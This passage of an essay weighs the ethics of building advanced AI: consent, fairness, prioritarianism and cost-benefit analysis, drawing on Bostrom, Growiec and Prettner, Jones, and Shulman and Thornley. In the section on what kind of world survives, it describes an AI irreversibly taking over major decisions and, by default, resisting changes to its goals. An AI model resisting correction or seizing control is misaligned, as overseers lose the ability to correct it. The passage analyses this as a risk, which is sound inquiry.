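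Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that we endanger other people without their permission all the time. We might run someone over on the way to work, or play outside and catch a disease that ends up killing everyone. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that imposing any risk at all requires consent. Häggström doesn't hold that view, since he accepts that a risk of one in $10^{30}$ is too small to worry about. But even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,000 deaths on average, and the risks under discussion are tens of thousands of times larger.

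A better reply in defense of the survival condition is that doing nothing also exposes people to risk without their consent. In the worked example, humanity faces a 9.5% risk over the century if nobody builds AI, and nobody voted for that risk either. A defender could add that doctors operate on unconscious patients without asking when delay would be dangerous. But people can be asked about AI, and if waiting ten years is safer than building now, there is plenty of time to hold votes. The emergency exception would apply only in unusual cases, such as when a careless rival is about to launch.

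Adding a requirement can therefore meet the objection. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, demands strong public buy-in. Under that requirement, a majority might refuse a project that would have made everyone safer. Doctors accept a similar risk when they let a patient refuse an operation, but that patient endangers only himself, while the majority would also be deciding for the minority who wanted the project.

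### What kind of world survives

The definition of existential catastrophe covers tyrannies that permanently destroy nearly all of humanity's prospects, but not a regime that keeps people comfortable and moderately free and can never be replaced. Suppose AI gives humanity a 95% chance of surviving the century under such a regime, and the resulting world is worth 60 on a scale where a free world is worth 100. Building AI then has an expected value of $0.95 \times 60 = 57$, compared with 90.5 for never building it. The project passes the comparative clause because it improves the odds of survival, even though it makes the future much worse in expectation.

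In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner give a reason to expect this kind of trade-off. They think AI could raise economic growth to 20% or 30% a year only if machines did every essential task, including high-level management, politics and military command. If people kept making those decisions, they would slow everything else down. Companies and armies that kept people in charge would also lose to those that didn't. AI would therefore take over the most important decisions, and Growiec and Prettner expect this to be irreversible.

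An AI in that position might care about human welfare and still create a future that many people would hate. Growiec and Prettner compare three goals it might have:

- An AI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living.
- An AI that maximised average welfare would want fewer people, and might limit births or even kill some of the population.
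- An AI that cared only about the worst-off person would redistribute wealth until everyone had the same amount.

Humanity could survive under any of them. By default, the AI would also resist changes to its goal, because a new goal would make it worse at achieving the current one.

The best reply is that only survivors can improve a bad world. This is convincing if the problem is poverty or a dictator who will eventually die, but it fails if nobody can correct the system in charge.

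We could therefore require that people keep the ability to correct or replace the AI after launch. OpenAI's promise never to build superintelligence at the cost of human control is similar. If Growiec and Prettner are right, we would then lose much of the extra growth. We needn't lose the gain in survival, since an AI can design vaccines without commanding an army. The choice would be harder if only an AI with control over the whole world could remove the other dangers. People might then reasonably prefer a somewhat lower chance of survival to permanent rule by a machine. Someone who lets survival alone decide can't take that preference into account.

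### Who takes the risk and who gains

The taxi driver shares both the danger and the five minutes with his passengers. AI executives would also die if humanity went extinct, but they stand to gain much more than most people if things go well. Bostrom acknowledges that participants in a successful launch might receive disproportionate profits and glory, and that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. He leaves these questions aside because his paper is about timing.

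Besides citing the arguments about rivals, Häggström thinks company leaders keep developing advanced AI because they are overconfident about solving alignment in time and face commercial pressure. He stresses that explaining this behaviour doesn't excuse it.

Under the comparative clause, a developer can't justify a project by its own profits, because the project must improve humanity's chance of survival. But such a project can still increase the risk to many people alive today. In the worked example, building now exposes everyone to a 5% risk at once, while the background risk of 0.1% a year builds up slowly. A person with 80 years left would face a background risk of about 7.7% over their lifetime, so building makes them safer. A person with 20 years left would face only about 2%, so building more than doubles their risk of dying in a catastrophe. Building lowers the risk only for people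 with more than about 51 years left, which most adults don't have. Unless AI also lengthens their lives, those adults would take on extra risk mainly for the sake of children and people not yet born.

Developers could compensate them, but only in advance, since an extinction would leave nobody to pay. The sums would be huge. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. At that rate, a person who took on an extra 3% risk would be owed $300,000.

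A defender can reply that unfairness is a good reason to share the gains from a project that makes humanity safer, rather than to forbid it. That seems right. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, and governments could tax the profits and spend the revenue on the people who gain least. They would have to make these arrangements before the launch, because a company that controlled superintelligence might be too powerful to tax.

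### The people who would die waiting

Every day 170,000 people die, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If AI could prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths among people alive today, on average, as raising the risk of killing everyone by 0.8 percentage points. The survival condition includes the extinction risk but not the ordinary deaths.

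Suppose a project gives humanity a 90.4% chance of surviving the century, compared with 90.5% if nobody builds AI. It fails the condition by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that difference amounts to eight million expected deaths, as many as disease, ageing and accidents cause in 47 days. If the project would cure most diseases, it is hard to tell a dying patient that such a small shortfall should rule it out.

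Bostrom describes treatments that such patients could miss. Superintelligence might let doctors regrow neurons destroyed by Alzheimer's disease, or eliminate every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. It might also relieve poverty and reduce the suffering of animals.

The strongest reply is that a project that fails the condition should usually be delayed rather than abandoned. If safety work cuts the project's 9.6% transition risk by a fifth in a year, the project will easily beat never building. Developers could also release narrow medical tools in the meantime, if these added no risk. And the comparison with 47 days of ordinary deaths leaves out everyone who would have lived later, whose lives matter enormously on the impersonal view.

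The reply is weaker if safety research stalls, because the ban could then last indefinitely. It also doesn't help people who die before the postponed cure arrives.

### Giving priority to the worst off

Many people think that helping someone matters more if that person is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success. The old and sick are also less likely to survive a delay.

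A simple example shows how this can change a decision. Suppose the risk is 50% now and safety work cuts it by a fifth each year. One person has five years left on average and another has 60, with a constant yearly risk of death for each. Their chances of living to see a successful launch are:

| | Launch now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Person with 5 years left | 50% | 31% |
| Person with 60 years left | 50% | 77% |

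If both people count equally, waiting is better because their chances total 108 points, compared with 100 for launching now. If the first person's chances count more than about 1.4 times as much as the second's, launching now is better.

Bostrom thinks that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, and so have less time to wait. Their populations are younger, but he thinks their shorter lives outweigh this.

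The argument depends on who counts as badly off. The old get priority if it is people with few years left, and the young do if it is people who have lived few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines that there is only one dose of a treatment for a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old, who will each die at 30 without it and could live to 50 with it. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

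Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans. By that measure, people around 80 may be the worst off in rich countries, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. This also favours an early launch. He finds the result less clear in poor countries, where many children die young.

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. The very long lives that AI might make possible would then be worth much less. The young would have the most to lose from an early launch, since they might never reach 70, and the old would have little at stake. If the person in the example with five years left is already over 70, the decision depends almost entirely on the younger person, who is better off waiting.

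Bostrom thinks the full cup view is attractive mainly because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and dependence. If AI restored people's health, he sees no reason why their lives should stop being valuable at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that many old people still value their lives highly, but not of how much they would value another thousand years.

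A defender of caution can also reply without relying on the full cup view. Bostrom identifies the worst off by how people would fare without AI, but a prioritarian could instead look at how people's lives actually turn out. A child killed at five by a failed launch would then be among the worst-off people who have ever lived, with a stronger claim than someone who dies of cancer at 80. If the worst off are identified this way, giving them priority can favour waiting.

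The argument doesn't clearly support an early launch, but it counts against basing the decision on humanity's survival alone. Under either version, a government must consider who dies and when, as well as whether humanity continues.

### Cost-benefit analysis as an alternative

Cost-benefit analysis counts both the people who would die in a catastrophe and those who would die waiting for advanced AI. It can justify a lot of safety work without assigning astronomical value to the future. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% or more over a century. They conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times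 the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a programme that includes pandemic defences, measures against nuclear war and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

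About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the programme is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, a reduction of that size yields benefits more than 20 times the cost. The weak point is the size of the reduction, which they argue is plausible but do not measure.

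Governments also shouldn't demand unlimited sacrifices for survival. A policy based on the overwhelming value of future generations could require much higher taxes, cuts to medical care, and regulation so cautious that people would miss out on cures. Voters would reject it. Cost-benefit analysis relies largely on what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risks, so it rarely requires much more from them than they would choose to give. In that way, it respects consent better than a rule that puts survival first.

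Jones asks how much a society should spend to reduce the risk from AI if it cares only about people now alive. His answer depends on the size of the risk, how much spending can reduce it and how long people have to act. He ran ten million simulations with different values for these and other unknowns. When the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce a 0.3% risk of death from COVID-19.

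Spending nothing on safety work can be the best choice because the work may be ineffective. With Jones's central values, the first dollar of spending brings about three dollars of benefit. If safety work were five times less effective, that dollar would bring only 60 cents.

These calculations are about how much to spend on safety, which the survival condition doesn't address. A government could use the condition to decide which projects to allow, and use cost-benefit analysis to set its safety budget. The two methods conflict only when a project lowers the chance of survival but brings large benefits.

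Growiec and Prettner study that case. They ask when a planner acting for everyone would rather have no transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In one version, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and by 30% with one, but a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. The discount rate is 3%. The middle column of the table gives the highest risk their planner would accept for different values of $\gamma$, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

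| $\gamma$ | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner think values of $\gamma$ above 1 are the most realistic, and conclude that the planner would tolerate almost no risk. (Their text gives 0.0028% for the middle row, but this seems to be a slip, since the figure in their table is a probability of 0.0028.)

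The tiny figures depend on an extremely high value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a minimum at which life has no value, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of average consumption, compared with about six years in Jones's earlier paper. The right-hand column uses six years in Growiec and Prettner's formula, and in its middle row the planner accepts a 16% risk.

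The model also leaves out things that would make AI more attractive. It assumes that the world without AI has no existential risk, and that AI makes people richer but doesn't make them live longer. Jones's 2024 results suggest that longer lives would raise the acceptable risk a lot. So we can't rely on claims that cost-benefit analysis rules out nearly all risk from AI, or that it justifies large gambles.

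The table is also relevant to fairness. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and executives whose careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. On their figures, someone with a $\gamma$ of 1 would accept a 45% risk on behalf of people who, with a $\gamma$ of 1.5, would refuse any risk above 0.28%.

Defenders of the survival condition can use another of Growiec and Prettner's results against cost-benefit analysis. With a $\gamma$ of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction in return for faster growth, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. With a $\gamma$ of 1, 42 years would be enough, and the extinction would kill many people who are alive today. The planner accepts these trades because of discounting. At 3% a year, a loss 196 years from now counts for only 0.28% as much as the same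 loss today. Most people would think a calculation that justified such a trade was badly flawed, and the survival condition would rule the trade out.

A lower discount rate reduces this problem. At 0.2% a year and a $\gamma$ of 1.5, extinction would have to be more than 3,500 years away. But a government then has to defend its discount rate, as well as its estimates of $\gamma$, the value of life and future growth. The survival condition requires only the two probabilities of survival, which are already hard to estimate.

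This argument strongly supports using the condition when a project might lower the chance of survival by several percentage points, since errors in the other estimates could then be disastrous, but it gives little reason to refuse a cure for most diseases over a tenth of a point. A government could let benefits count when the total reduction in the chance of survival stayed within a small fixed limit, and apply the condition strictly above it. That would answer the dying patient's complaint in the case of the 90.4% project, but it would require giving up the principle that no benefit can justify any reduction in the chance of survival. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis would still object to the limit, since even a cautious version of Jones's planner would accept a risk of about 2% for fast enough growth.
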